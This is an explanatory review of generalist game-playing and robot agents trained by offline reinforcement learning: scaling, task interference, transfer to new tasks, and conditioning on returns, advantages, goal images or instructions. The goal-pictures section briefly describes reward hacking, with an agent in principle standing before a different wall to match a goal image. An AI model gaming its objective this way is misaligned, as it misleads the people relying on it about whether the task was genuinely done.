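The way scaled Q-learning represents values cannot explain why it improves with size, because Lee and colleagues had already used the same representation. ResNets improved with size under either loss, which suggests that the network design is the main cause. The comparison is imperfect because the Impala scores come from Lee and colleagues, who trained their Q-learning networks on about 256 million examples, compared with about 5 billion for the 80-million-parameter ResNet. But they also tried batches up to 16 times larger, with little effect, so the length of training is probably not the main reason for the difference.

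The table gives interquartile means for the 40 games with human scores.

| Training data | Average of the recordings | Scaled Q-learning, 80 million parameters | Multi-Game Decision Transformer, 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal (full DQN runs) | 93.5% | 114.1% | 111.8% |
| Sub-optimal (first 20% of each run) | 51% | 77.8% | 30.6% |

Each agent was trained only once per dataset. With near-optimal data, the 2.3-point gap is small enough to be due to chance, although the medians differ more, at 98.9% and 78.2%. The 2022 claim that value-based methods fail to scale therefore applies only to one implementation.

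### Return input, transformer or supervised loss?

Unlike Lee and colleagues' Q-learning agent, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer receives a return, uses a transformer, and is trained with a supervised loss to predict recorded data. Lee and colleagues ran two further comparisons that help separate the effects of these differences.

To test the effect of the return input, Lee and colleagues also trained behavioural cloning transformers of the same three sizes. They report that the alternatives to the Decision Transformer either levelled off or improved much more slowly with size. This makes sense when the recordings mix good and poor play, because a network that imitates them all more accurately still plays at about their average level. A target return lets the larger network use its extra accuracy to imitate the better episodes. But Gato improved with size without receiving returns, so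 the return input is not essential for such improvement. Reed and colleagues had already removed most of the poor play from Gato's training data, so imitating the data more accurately led to better play.

To test how much the transformer matters, return-conditioned Impala networks were trained with about 5, 30 and 60 million parameters. They ranked between conservative Q-learning and the Decision Transformer. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* notes that these networks also scored worse as they grew, so a return input and a supervised loss are not enough to make every network scale. A transformer is not essential for scaling either, since ResNets can scale with Q-learning.

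The role of the supervised loss is harder to isolate, because scaled Q-learning contains one too. If a program turns the values into action probabilities with the usual softmax formula,

P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

then the bracketed term in its loss equals −log P(a | s), the loss used for behavioural cloning. Removing this term cut the interquartile mean from 114.1% to 13.5%. Learning values across 40 games therefore worked well only when the network also learned to favour the recorded actions.

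The best-supported explanation is that scaling needs a suitable network and a stable training signal, and that a return input helps when the data mix good and bad play. Neither paper includes a ResNet trained to predict actions from returns or a transformer trained with scaled Q-learning, two combinations that would test this explanation more directly.

### What happens when tasks are added?

Adding tasks brings more data, but the same parameters must then fit more tasks. Reed and colleagues trained their smallest architecture, with 79 million parameters, on the 50 Meta-World tasks alone, and it succeeded in 96.6% of attempts. Gato, which had 15 times as many parameters but was also trained on hundreds of other tasks, exceeded 90% of the expert's score on only three of its 45 Meta-World tasks. The two figures measure different things and the training data also differed, but they suggest that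 a small network can be enough when it is trained on fewer kinds of task.

Some tasks are also much easier to learn than others. Gallouédec and colleagues found that JAT, their smaller version of Gato, reached 90% of the expert's score in BabyAI after 30,000 of its 250,000 training steps. By the end of training, its interquartile mean score was 99% of the expert's in BabyAI but only 14.1% in Atari. They suspect that learning one BabyAI task helps with the others because the tasks are so similar, but they did not test this.

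JAT's training was adjusted by hand to balance the tasks, so that errors in controlling a double pendulum, for example, counted 50 times as much as errors in most other tasks. The JAT paper names learning very different tasks together as a main challenge for future work. Better recordings to train on would also help, since JAT's expert in Asterix averaged about 3,700 points, while a strong published agent had scored 999,153.

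Interference between tasks is visible in the gradients, which determine how training changes each parameter. Suppose three tasks call for changes of +2, +1 and −1.5 to the same parameter. The average is +0.5, so the update moves the parameter in the wrong direction for the third task. In *HarmoDT*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024) measured how often each task's gradient had the same sign as the average. Agreement fell considerably when they increased the number of Meta-World tasks from 5 to 50.

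Their remedy gives each task a mask that switches off 20% of the network's parameters. During training, the program regularly scores the active parameters for each task:

H = A + λ · I

A is the product of the task's gradient and the average gradient, so it is positive when the two have the same sign. I measures how important the parameter is to the task, and λ balances A and I. The program switches off a few of the lowest-scoring parameters and switches on the same number of masked ones whose gradients now align best with the average.

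The table shows success rates on near-optimal data. The baseline is the Prompting Decision Transformer, which receives a short demonstration and a target return. Both networks have 1.47 million parameters.

| Number of tasks | Prompting Decision Transformer | HarmoDT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 74.1% | 88.0% |
| 50 | 69.3% | 82.2% |

Fixed random masks raised the 50-task result to 75.4%, so almost half of the gain came from giving tasks different sets of parameters. The masks also helped more than extra parameters did. On 50 tasks, HarmoDT with 0.87 million parameters scored 72.8%, while the baseline with 2.06 million scored 71.0%. One drawback is that the program needs the task's identity to apply the right mask. *Soft Conflict-Resolution Decision Transformer for Offline Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the on-off masks with graded ones.

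Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer*, extended the test to 160 simulated control tasks. Scores fell quickly as the number of tasks grew to 40, and more slowly beyond 80. Enlarging the Prompting Decision Transformer past 20 million parameters did not meaningfully improve performance, whatever the number of tasks. The researchers also consider the gains reported for Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer small for the number of parameters added.

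Their own method, M3DT, divides the work between a shared network and a set of smaller networks called experts. Training has three stages:

1. The shared network learns all the tasks, but training stops when the conflict between gradients reaches its peak.
2. The program groups tasks with similar gradients and trains one expert on each group, leaving the shared network unchanged.
3. A router learns how much weight to give each expert in a given situation, while everything else stays fixed.

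The scores below are on a normalised scale, with higher numbers better.

| Method | Parameters | 10 tasks | 80 tasks | 160 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting Decision Transformer, small | 1.5 million | 82.4 | 65.1 | 61.5 |
| Prompting Decision Transformer, large | 173 million | 88.2 | 75.7 | 71.7 |
| HarmoDT, large | 173 million | 86.6 | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| M3DT | 48, 98 and 174 million | 89.2 | 80.7 | 78.2 |

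Increasing the size of the Prompting Decision Transformer helped more with many tasks than with few, but the large version still did worse on 160 tasks than the small version did on 10. HarmoDT's advantage almost disappeared on this wider mix of tasks. M3DT did best, and its training procedure was essential. When Kong and colleagues instead trained all parts of a network with the same kind of experts at once, it scored 71.9 on 160 tasks, about the same as the large Prompting Decision Transformer.

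M3DT's score stopped improving at about 40 experts, or four tasks per expert, partly because so many experts are harder for the router to weight well. All the experts also run at every step, so adding more makes the agent slower.

The 20-million-parameter ceiling may apply to the kind of task Kong and colleagues used rather than to Decision Transformers in general, since Lee and colleagues' Atari agents improved up to 200 million parameters. Kong and colleagues' agents received short lists of numbers, such as joint positions, while the Atari agents had to interpret images and learned from billions of recorded steps. A larger network has more to learn from such data.

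In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) used value-based learning to train one agent by trial and error on 200 tasks, including movement, object handling and arcade games. Its scores also rose steadily with more parameters and more data. Their method, MR.Q, learns the value of each action and learns to predict the reward, whether the episode will end, and the network's internal description of the next situation. It uses these predictions only to train the network, not to plan ahead.

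A simpler experiment by Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggests why the predictions help. They trained PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, at four network sizes on two simulated bodies, one task at a time. When PPO learned from reward alone, larger networks improved its scores little or not at all. Adding the predictions raised its scores at every size. As with scaled Q-learning, an extra supervised signal helped a reward-based method make use of a larger network.

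MR.Q collects new experience as it learns, so these results do not show how well it would scale on fixed recordings. It also receives a written instruction for each task, whereas the Multi-Game Decision Transformer has to recognise the game from the screen.

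## Do their skills carry over to games and tasks they were not trained on?

An agent can approach an unfamiliar game in three ways. It can play immediately, using only its observations. It can learn from demonstrations supplied in its context, while the network's parameters stay fixed. Or the network can be fine-tuned, meaning trained further on recordings of the new game. Fine-tuning gives the agent the most help, and it usually produces a separate copy of the network for each new game.

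Both 2022 teams relied on fine-tuning to adapt their agents to new games or tasks. Reed and colleagues had also tried prompting Gato in new environments but saw no significant gain. Lee and colleagues wrote that it remained unclear whether their agent could adapt without further training.

### Five held-out Atari games

Lee and colleagues had set aside Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner, which between them involve mazes, tracking a ball, and shooting vertically and horizontally. For each game they fine-tuned a copy of the Multi-Game Decision Transformer on 1% of the recordings, or roughly 500,000 steps, sampled evenly from DQN's whole training run so that the data again mixed weak and strong play. Fine-tuning took 100,000 updates, compared with 10 million for the original training.

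Lee and colleagues put four other methods through the same two stages. One was conservative Q-learning, which they also trained from scratch on each new game. The other three mainly learn to represent what is on the screen. Contrastive predictive coding learns to match each screen with the next one, BERT fills in hidden parts of a recorded sequence, and attentive contrastive learning adds action prediction to BERT. These three then learned each new game by behavioural cloning.

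The Decision Transformer did best in all five games, and every pretrained method beat Q-learning trained from scratch. Lee and colleagues published these results only as a chart, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. The comparison with Q-learning is also uneven, because each update used 256 examples for the Decision Transformer but only 32 for Q-learning. The experiment had no Decision Transformer trained from scratch, so it does not show how much that method gained from the other 41 games.

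*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* repeated the test with scaled Q-learning on the same five games, and included networks trained from scratch. Pretraining raised scaled Q-learning's average score by 45%, and the pretrained version beat the other methods, including the pretrained Decision Transformer, by 82% on average. Only the image-processing layers kept their pretrained weights, while the layers that turn their output into action values restarted from random weights, so the 45% gain came from what the network had learned about processing Atari screens.

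The same paper tested fine-tuning by trial and error on altered versions of familiar games. Freeway gained buses and faster traffic, Hero started at level 5, and Breakout's bricks were invisible except just after the ball hit one. The pretrained network did better than a DQN agent that had practised 16 times as long on the altered game. But on an entirely new game, Space Invaders, trial-and-error fine-tuning did not work well with any pretrained network. The researchers suspect that learning from recordings does too little to teach an agent how to explore. Fine-tuning on someone else's recordings of the new game avoids this problem, because they already show which actions earn points.

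### Gato's four held-out tasks

Reed and colleagues tested which parts of Gato's training help with a new task. They removed four tasks from the data and trained three 364-million-parameter versions: one on everything else, one only on tasks from the same domain as the new task, and one only on text and images. A fourth network started from random weights. They then fine-tuned each network on between 1 and 1,000 good demonstrations of the new task.

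| Held-out task | Everything else | Same domain only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a cart | Best | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembly with a robot arm (Meta-World) | Best, by a smaller margin | Second best | Worse than random weights |
| Collecting apples in the right order (3D maze world) | No better than same domain only | Close to the maximum score | Some benefit |
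| Boxing (Atari) | Worse than random weights | Worse than random weights | Worse than random weights |

The cart and assembly tasks involve no images, so the benefit there came from experience controlling other bodies. The images in the apple task look fairly natural, which may be why training on photographs and captions helped.

It is harder to explain why pretraining made the results worse in Boxing. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game's screens look too different from the rest of the data. That explanation is more plausible for the version trained on photographs than for the one trained on other Atari games, since pretraining on Atari did help in the five games that Lee and colleagues held out. Boxing may also be too easy for pretraining to matter, since all three offline agents in Lee and colleagues' score table exceed 90 points, against a human reference of 12. That would explain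 the lack of a benefit, but not the worse results. Boxing could also be an exception, since it was the only Atari game in the test.

### New tasks for robots

Gato could stack unfamiliar shapes without fine-tuning, as long as the goal was still to put the red block on the blue one. After fine-tuning on ten demonstrations with the new shapes, it matched the agent that had produced them, and with 100 to 1,000 it surpassed that agent.

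Reed and colleagues then changed the goal to stacking a blue block on a green one, which no robot had done in Gato's original training data. They recorded 500 demonstrations in 2 hours and 45 minutes by steering the arm with a 3D mouse. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts on the real robot. A network trained from scratch on the demonstrations succeeded in 0.5% (1 of 200). It consistently moved towards the blue block and sometimes picked it up, but almost never completed a stable stack. It had apparently learned what the task was, but not the fine control that Gato already had from stacking red on blue. Gato's fine-tuning data also included some simulated demonstrations of the new task, which may explain part of the gap.

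*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) applied Gato's design to a much wider range of robot tasks. RoboCat receives an image of the completed task instead of a demonstration. The last frame of any recorded episode can serve as this image, even if the attempt failed, because the robot did reach the state it shows. The network's context covers only about three time steps, so RoboCat learns new tasks by fine-tuning.

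To measure transfer, the team trained a version of RoboCat on a limited set of building tasks. With a real robot, this version never managed to stack the blue block on the green one at first, but it succeeded 82% of the time after 100 demonstrations and 88% after 500. The comparison with Gato's 60% is not entirely fair, because RoboCat had already been trained with these block shapes. In simulation, the same version could stack blue on green from the start with one type of robot arm but not with another.

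The full version of RoboCat trained on 240 tasks. The table shows its success rates on new tasks after fine-tuning on real demonstrations.

| New task | 500 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a gear with an unfamiliar arm and a three-fingered hand | 56% | 86% |
| Putting fruit into a bowl | 84% | 84% |
| Taking fruit out of a bowl | 64% | 72% |
| Removing wooden shapes from matching holes | 70% | 82% |
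| Inserting wooden shapes into matching holes | 6% | 13% |

The unfamiliar arm needed twice as many control signals as any in the training data, and the limited version could not operate it at all before fine-tuning. Inserting the wooden shapes remained difficult even though RoboCat could already place gears on pegs 77% of the time. Unlike the gears, the shapes often have to be turned to fit.

The full version learned the fruit-and-bowl tasks better than the limited one, probably because it had practised lifting fruit. But it had also trained on more data, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more recordings.

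### Learning from examples in the context

Xu and colleagues tested their Prompting Decision Transformer mostly on tasks it had not trained on, without changing its parameters. The new tasks closely resembled the training tasks. For example, a simulated cheetah that had trained on 35 target speeds had to run at five others from the same range, and an ant that had trained on 45 directions had to run in five new ones. In one of the five groups of tasks, where a cheetah runs forwards or backwards, the training and test tasks were identical.

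Very short demonstrations were enough. The ant scored about 410 points with a two-step demonstration and 324 with a 40-step one, possibly because the longer demonstrations included some poor running. The network had already learned to run, so the demonstration only had to show which direction to run in, and two steps are enough for that. Two successors, *Hierarchical Prompt Decision Transformer* (2024) and *Pre-trained Language Models Improve the Few-shot Prompt Ability of Decision Transformer* (2024), also rely on short excerpts.

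A target return was usually a poor substitute for the demonstration, although it can help the ant tell whether it is running the right way. If it runs the wrong way, it earns little reward, so its remaining target hardly falls. Xu and colleagues also trained the ant on only eight directions and tested it on three outside their range. The version with a demonstration but no target return scored highest.

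The method failed when the new tasks called for movements the agent had never learned, because knowing which task to do is then of little use. On ML10, a Meta-World benchmark with ten training tasks and a separate set of test tasks, the agent did not generalise with or without target returns.

REGENT works around this limit by giving the network actions to copy. Sridhar and colleagues first built a much simpler agent, Retrieve and Play, which finds the recorded moment most similar to the present one and repeats the action taken then. In unfamiliar environments, this agent matched or beat the leading generalists of 2024. So if an agent has demonstrations of a new game, a good score in that game is weak evidence of general skill unless the agent also beats simple copying. REGENT adds a trained transformer to the retrieval step. It outperformed the earlier generalists even after they had been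 fine-tuned on demonstrations from the new environments.

REGENT still struggles with unfamiliar bodies and long tasks. In 2026, Polubarov and colleagues' agent, given much longer demonstrations, nearly matched the demonstrator's performance on new tasks in some domains but not in most.

### Playing at once, and the role of task coverage

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested teams of agents in four simulated environments, giving them neither a demonstration nor further training. In one environment, robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and the tasks differ in layout and number of robots. The networks learn from recordings by behavioural cloning or by one of two value-based methods, and receive no task label or target return.

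Networks that had trained on several tasks did much better on new ones than networks that had trained on a single task. Their average score was 5.4 times as high in the warehouse, 3.2 times in a combat game, 2.9 times in a grid game called Connector and 1.3 times in a foraging game. More recordings of the same warehouse tasks improved play on those tasks, but scores on new layouts soon levelled off. Adding more warehouse tasks lowered scores on the training tasks somewhat but raised scores on new ones. The RoboCat comparison could not separate the effect of more varied tasks from the effect of more data, and these results suggest that variety matters more for new tasks.

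Hidaoui and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly a trained policy can do on a new task:

shortfall on the new task ≤ ε + 2 · L · d

A policy's shortfall on a task is the best achievable return minus the return the policy gets. ε is the policy's largest shortfall on any training task, and d is the distance from the new task to the nearest training task. L is the most that any policy's return can change per unit of distance between tasks.

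The proof compares the trained policy with the best policy for the new task, in three steps:

1. Moving the best policy from the new task to the nearest training task changes its return by at most L · d.
2. On that training task, the trained policy is at most ε worse than any other policy.
3. Moving the trained policy back to the new task changes its return by at most L · d again.

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.05 and L is 0.5. If the nearest training task is 0.2 away, the shortfall is at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. Adding a training task 0.05 away lowers this limit to 0.10, provided the network learns it equally well. More recordings of the old tasks can reduce only ε.

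The theorem assumes that returns change gradually between tasks, and Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when tasks differ abruptly. Their distance measure uses the largest difference in rewards and consequences across all situations and actions, so a single situation that works differently can make two tasks count as far apart. For two unrelated Atari games, the limit would probably be too loose to be useful.

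The true distances are too hard to compute, so Hidaoui and colleagues estimated coverage from hand-picked features such as the number of robots and shelves. In every environment, estimated coverage rose with the number of training tasks, as the theory requires. This only weakly supports the theory, because adding a task can never increase the distance to the nearest one. The experiment itself is better evidence. It tests new tasks within a familiar environment, and the team leaves transfer between environments to future work.

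### What carries over, and what a target return adds

The clearest evidence of transfer is for perception, since keeping only the image processing from scaled Q-learning improved results on new Atari games. Motor patterns also carry over, at least between similar robot tasks, where Gato and RoboCat needed far fewer demonstrations than networks without that earlier training. The ability to recognise a task from a few steps carries over too, but it helps only when the task requires movements the network has already learned.

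Setting a high target return does not give the agent new skills, because the network must already know which actions lead to high scores in that game. For a new game, it has no recordings that link actions to returns, so it can only extrapolate from games that look similar. If several training games reward the player for touching bright objects and a new game takes points away for it, a high target would steer the agent towards those objects, and a higher one might do so more strongly.

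Fine-tuning provides this knowledge, and a high target return can then steer the model towards the play in the better episodes, as it does in the training games. This may explain part of the Multi-Game Decision Transformer's lead on the five held-out games, since the three representation-learning methods cloned the same mixed recordings without a return. Lee and colleagues also trained a behavioural cloning transformer on the same 41 games, but they did not report results from fine-tuning it on the held-out games. Those results would have shown how much of the lead came from the target return and how much from transfer.

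## Is a target return the best way to steer a general agent?

For an agent that does many tasks, a target return has the drawbacks that it requires recorded rewards and that the same number means different things in different games. Instead of relying on a request for a high return, the newer agents in this section use other inputs: a label that marks an action as better than usual (its advantage), a picture of the desired result, or a written instruction.

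| Input | Labels it needs | Does it compare across tasks? | What it leaves to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Rewards | No, each task has its own range | Which task to do, and whether skill or luck earned the return |
| Advantage | Rewards and an estimate of the expected outcome | Largely, although "better than usual" depends on what is usual in the recordings | Which task to do, and how good the better actions are |
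| Goal state | None, since later moments in a recording can serve as goals | Any task with a visible result can use one, but it gives no measure of quality | How to get there, and which details matter |
| Written instruction | Text matched to behaviour | Yes, as far as the network understands the text | How well and how fast to do the task |

Of the four inputs, only a target return can specify an exact level of play. An advantage doesn't identify the task, so a general agent conditioned on one needs a second input. No study below compares all four inputs on one network, so the comparison here is based on how each input works and on separate experiments.

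### Marking actions as better or worse

Kumar and colleagues found in 2019 that conditioning on advantages worked better than conditioning on returns. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied advantage conditioning to a general robot policy at the company Physical Intelligence. The model takes camera images and a written command, such as "make me an espresso", and controls two robot arms 50 times a second.

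The reward is simple enough to suit almost any task. The agent loses one point at each step and receives a large penalty at the end of a failed episode. A person only has to label each episode as a success or a failure. The return at any step of a successful episode is the negative of the number of steps left.

A second network, the value function, learns to predict this return from the images and the command. Its predictions run from −1 to 0 in every task, because the program divides them by the length of the task's longest episode. The advantage compares two predictions made 50 steps, or one second, apart:

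A = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts that 300 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. Before rescaling, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = +20, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the second prediction were 280, the advantage would be −30.

The program then compares each advantage with a threshold for that task and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. In the first stage of training, about 30% of the demonstration data gets a positive label. Later, about 40% of the robot's own attempts usually do. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the figure was 10%, because the robot already succeeded often but worked slowly. Actions that a human operator takes to correct the robot always count as positive.

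### Why the mark improves the policy

Write π_ref for the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, o for the images and command, and I for the event that an action counts as an improvement. Amin and colleagues start from a known result. The policy

π̂(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) · P(I | o, a)^β

does at least as well as π_ref, provided that the probability of improvement rises with the advantage. Bayes' rule gives this probability in terms of actions:

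P(I | o, a) = P(I | o) · π_ref(a | I, o) / π_ref(a | o)

The factor P(I | o) is the same for every action, so it drops out:

π̂(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) · [π_ref(a | I, o) / π_ref(a | o)]^β

With β = 1, the two copies of π_ref(a | o) cancel and leave π_ref(a | I, o), the distribution that the network learns for actions marked "positive". The robot can therefore run the improved policy by keeping the mark set to "positive". Expert action inference uses Bayes' rule in a similar way, but it assumes a link between return and expertise, whereas π∗0.6 estimates which actions were better. The guarantee holds only as far as those estimates are correct.

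During training, the program leaves out the mark 30% of the time, so the network also learns π_ref(a | o). A user can raise β above 1 at run time to favour the better actions more strongly. Suppose the recorded robots pulled hard on a cloth in 20% of all cases, but in 60% of the cases with a positive mark. The new policy pulls hard 60% of the time with β = 1, 90% with β = 2 and 98% with β = 3.

Amin and colleagues warn that high values of β can push actions to the edge of what the network has learned and make the robot move too aggressively. They mainly used the threshold to control how selective the policy is, and set β between 1.5 and 2.5 where this helped. A stricter threshold also favours the best actions, but the network still learns from examples of them instead of exaggerating a difference at run time.

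### Practice on real robots

The full method, called RECAP, alternates between practice and retraining:

1. The value function and then the policy train on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks.
2. The policy trains further on demonstrations of one target task, with every mark set to "positive".
3. The robot attempts the task. People label the outcomes and sometimes take over to correct mistakes.
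4. The value function retrains on all the data for that task, including failures, and produces new marks.
5. The policy retrains with the new marks, and the cycle returns to step 3.

Both networks restart from their step 1 versions in each cycle, which helps stop errors from building up. One cycle was often enough for a large improvement.

The final robots completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as the policy from step 2 when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and failed about half as often. Success rates exceeded 90% on every main task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Two cycles without human corrections raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%. Box assembly slowed after the first cycle, but after the second the robot completed twice as many boxes per hour as at the start.

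These gains come from the whole procedure, including new data and, in some tasks, human corrections. A separate test on T-shirts and shorts better isolates the mark's contribution. Amin and colleagues trained policies on the same robot data with the trial-and-error method PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates good actions more heavily instead of marking them. Both methods' policies completed far fewer tasks per hour than RECAP's. This is good evidence for advantage conditioning on one task, but the test did not include return conditioning.

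### How much of the luck problem remains?

In the earlier example, a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and a safe action always pays 5. A policy conditioned on a return of 10 always gambles. If the recorded agents chose each action half the time, the expected return is 3. The safe action's true advantage is then 5 − 3 = +2 and the gamble's is 1 − 3 = −2, so with a threshold of 0 only the safe action gets a positive mark.

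π∗0.6 has to estimate advantages from single episodes, however. If the gamble pays out more than 50 steps later, the calculation ends before the result is known. The value function then supplies the average outcome of 1, and the gamble correctly gets a negative mark. If the gamble pays out within the 50 steps, a win has an estimated advantage of 10 − 3 = +7 and gets a positive mark.

Even then, conditioning on the mark works much better than conditioning on a target return of 10. With a threshold of 0, all the safe actions and a tenth of the gambles get positive marks, so the policy gambles about 9% of the time and earns 4.6 on average. But with a threshold of 3, only the winning gambles would get positive marks, and the policy would always gamble. A strict threshold avoids the aggressive movements that a high β can cause, but it makes the policy more likely to copy actions that succeeded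 by luck.

In the first stage of training, the advantage is the actual return of the whole episode minus the prediction, so all later luck affects the estimate. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this version is noisier but find that it works well with large amounts of varied data.

The 50-step version can also help with stitching. In the earlier example, no recorded agent that started at A reached the reward, but agents from B passed through the same junction and did. The value function predicts a better outcome at the junction than at A, so moving from A to the junction gets a positive mark. The right turn that follows also gets one. This works only if the junction looks the same wherever the agent came from.

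### Making the mark accurate and hard to ignore

A mark can fail because it is wrong or because it has little effect on the policy. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems. Its estimator takes two images and predicts "positive" or "negative" directly, rather than predicting a value for each and comparing the difference with a threshold. It learns from ordinary demonstrations, where a pair counts as positive if the second image comes more than 30 frames after the first. The estimator then compares each moment in the mixed recordings with the one 50 frames earlier. If the robot has dropped a bowl and is trying again, the later image shows little progress, so the mark is negative.

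In separate recordings of a bowl-stacking task, the estimator identified 79.2% of the useful moments, compared with 71.1% for a version of π∗0.6's labelling method. When either one marked a moment as useful, it was right about 98% of the time.

The second change is where the mark enters the policy. In π∗0.6, the mark is part of the text input, and its effect can fade before reaching the part of the network that generates movements. In ALIGN, the mark rescales and shifts the internal signals in every layer of that part.

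For each task, Wang and colleagues used 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 with deliberate retries, then tested each policy in 30 attempts on a real robot.

| Training method | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without marks | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| π∗0.6-style marks in the text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| ALIGN's marks in the text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN's marks in every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

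The rise from 50% to 90% is too large to explain by chance, but the smaller steps are less certain because there were only 30 attempts. The comparison also covers only the labelling method, not π∗0.6's practice on the robot.

ALIGN uses the time between images, rather than a reward, to measure progress. This makes labels easy to obtain, but the method may rate behavior as worse when it includes a careful pause before a difficult movement. The estimator also works only for the tasks it was trained on, so it lacks some of the generality that makes advantages attractive.

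The team also trained one policy on three tasks and named the task in a written instruction. The policy never unscrewed a bottle cap or hung a key, and it stacked the bowls 26.7% of the time. When the team also fed the task's category into every layer, success rose to 73.3% on the bottle cap, 50.0% on the key and 80.0% on the bowls. An instruction can therefore have too little effect on a policy, just as a target return can.

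### Using value estimates without a mark

A robot can also use value estimates without receiving them as an input. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested this in simulation with π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model that follows written commands. The robot practised picking up objects in up to 144 combinations of object and room. They compared three methods:

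- Filtered fine-tuning imitates the successful attempts.
- Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. The policy proposes 32 actions, and a network called a critic picks the one with the highest estimated value.
- OGPO trains the policy to produce actions that the critic rates highly.

All three methods improved on the practised tasks. When training covered several tasks, OGPO's success rate was 43 to 50 percentage points higher than filtered fine-tuning's, and best-of-N's was 15 to 21 points higher. The critic-based methods also carried over much better to new tasks, improving on the original policy by up to 58 points in new rooms and 39 points with new objects. Practising on only one task made the robot worse at handling new objects.

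Changing the policy sometimes made it worse. After practice on all 144 tasks, best-of-N lifted wine bottles, which were not among the practice objects, in about 44% of attempts. OGPO succeeded in about 12%, a lower rate than the original policy's.

Advantage conditioning was not among the three main methods. It trains by imitation, like filtered fine-tuning, but uses value estimates, like the other two, so it is unclear from these results how well it would transfer. Advantage-weighted regression worked well in an additional test here, although it had done poorly in π∗0.6's laundry test.

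Comparing returns across tasks can also be a problem for the critic. Korniak and colleagues found that critics that predict a distribution over returns did poorly with several tasks, and suspect the returns differed too much between tasks. π∗0.6's value function also predicts a distribution over returns, but it first rescales them for each task.

An input can also select how an agent does a task, while reward trains the policy separately. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) sorted demonstrations into six kinds of behaviour and gave each its own token. During practice, different tokens made the robot try different approaches, and reward trained both the policy and a small network that chooses the token. Average success on four sets of simulated tasks was 98.2%, compared with 96.8% for the same training method without tokens.

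### Pictures as goals

Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes Pan, a 4-billion-parameter network that takes as its goal a picture of the desired result, such as a longer cobblestone wall or a replanted field. Alex, one of Pantograph's founders, wrote on Hacker News that the company had trained Pan on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft videos.

Such videos don't contain rewards or a record of which keys the player pressed. Pantograph makes up for the missing rewards by using a later frame of each video as the goal for an earlier one. Schmidhuber relabelled pairs of moments in much the same way, and RoboCat used the last frame of an episode as the goal.

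A network can learn from these pairs roughly how likely a player is to reach the goal frame from the current one, without action labels. The agent then learns which controls to use from a smaller set of recordings that includes the actions. Reward is neither an input nor a training objective. The estimated chance of success plays a similar role to a value function, but it applies to any goal that a picture can show.

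Luck could still be a problem, because a player who finds a village by chance is also an example of success. A good estimate of the probability would average over the players who took the same route and found nothing.

Pantograph's results include reward hacking, in which an agent meets the stated objective but misses its purpose. This can happen without a reward function, because a goal picture is also an objective. The picture doesn't show which details matter, so an agent asked for a finished wall could in principle find a similar wall elsewhere and stand in front of it.

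Pan plays only Minecraft and does not understand language. A picture is also a poor way to express a request such as "don't damage the house on the way", which is about how the agent behaves rather than what the result looks like.

### Written instructions

Instructions can express such conditions, but someone has to match text to behaviour. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) did this for a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D games with a virtual keyboard and mouse. Some players described their recorded actions afterwards. In other sessions, one person gave instructions while another played, so the text came before the actions it was meant to cause.

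SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini model. It first learned to imitate these recordings, along with examples that included reasoning and dialogue added by a larger Gemini model. It then practised by trial and error in its training games, receiving a reward when a program confirmed that it had completed a task or answered a question correctly. SIMA 2 was therefore trained to earn reward, but it does not take reward as an input when it plays.

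SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in its training games and came close to human players, although it lagged behind them in combat and gathering resources. Because it builds on Gemini, it can follow instructions in French or German even though its game data contains only English instructions. It also accepts sketches as goals. SIMA Team reports that it generalises well to new games and can learn new skills there when Gemini sets the tasks and provides the rewards.

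Instructions do not make the agent stop when it finishes a task. The SIMA Team included examples of standing still after completing a task, and some tests limit how many actions the agent may take afterwards.

Game-playing agents can now play far more games and pursue much longer tasks than in 2022. Lumine 2 (December 2026) trained on 134 games and completes full commercial games. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents a single written goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents divided the work themselves and coordinated through the game's chat and a shared memory.

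The four agents beat Minecraft after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having died 605 times. They reached the dragon's dimension after about 13.5 hours, then spent another 13 hours destroying the ten crystals that heal the dragon. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* puts the cost at about $520.

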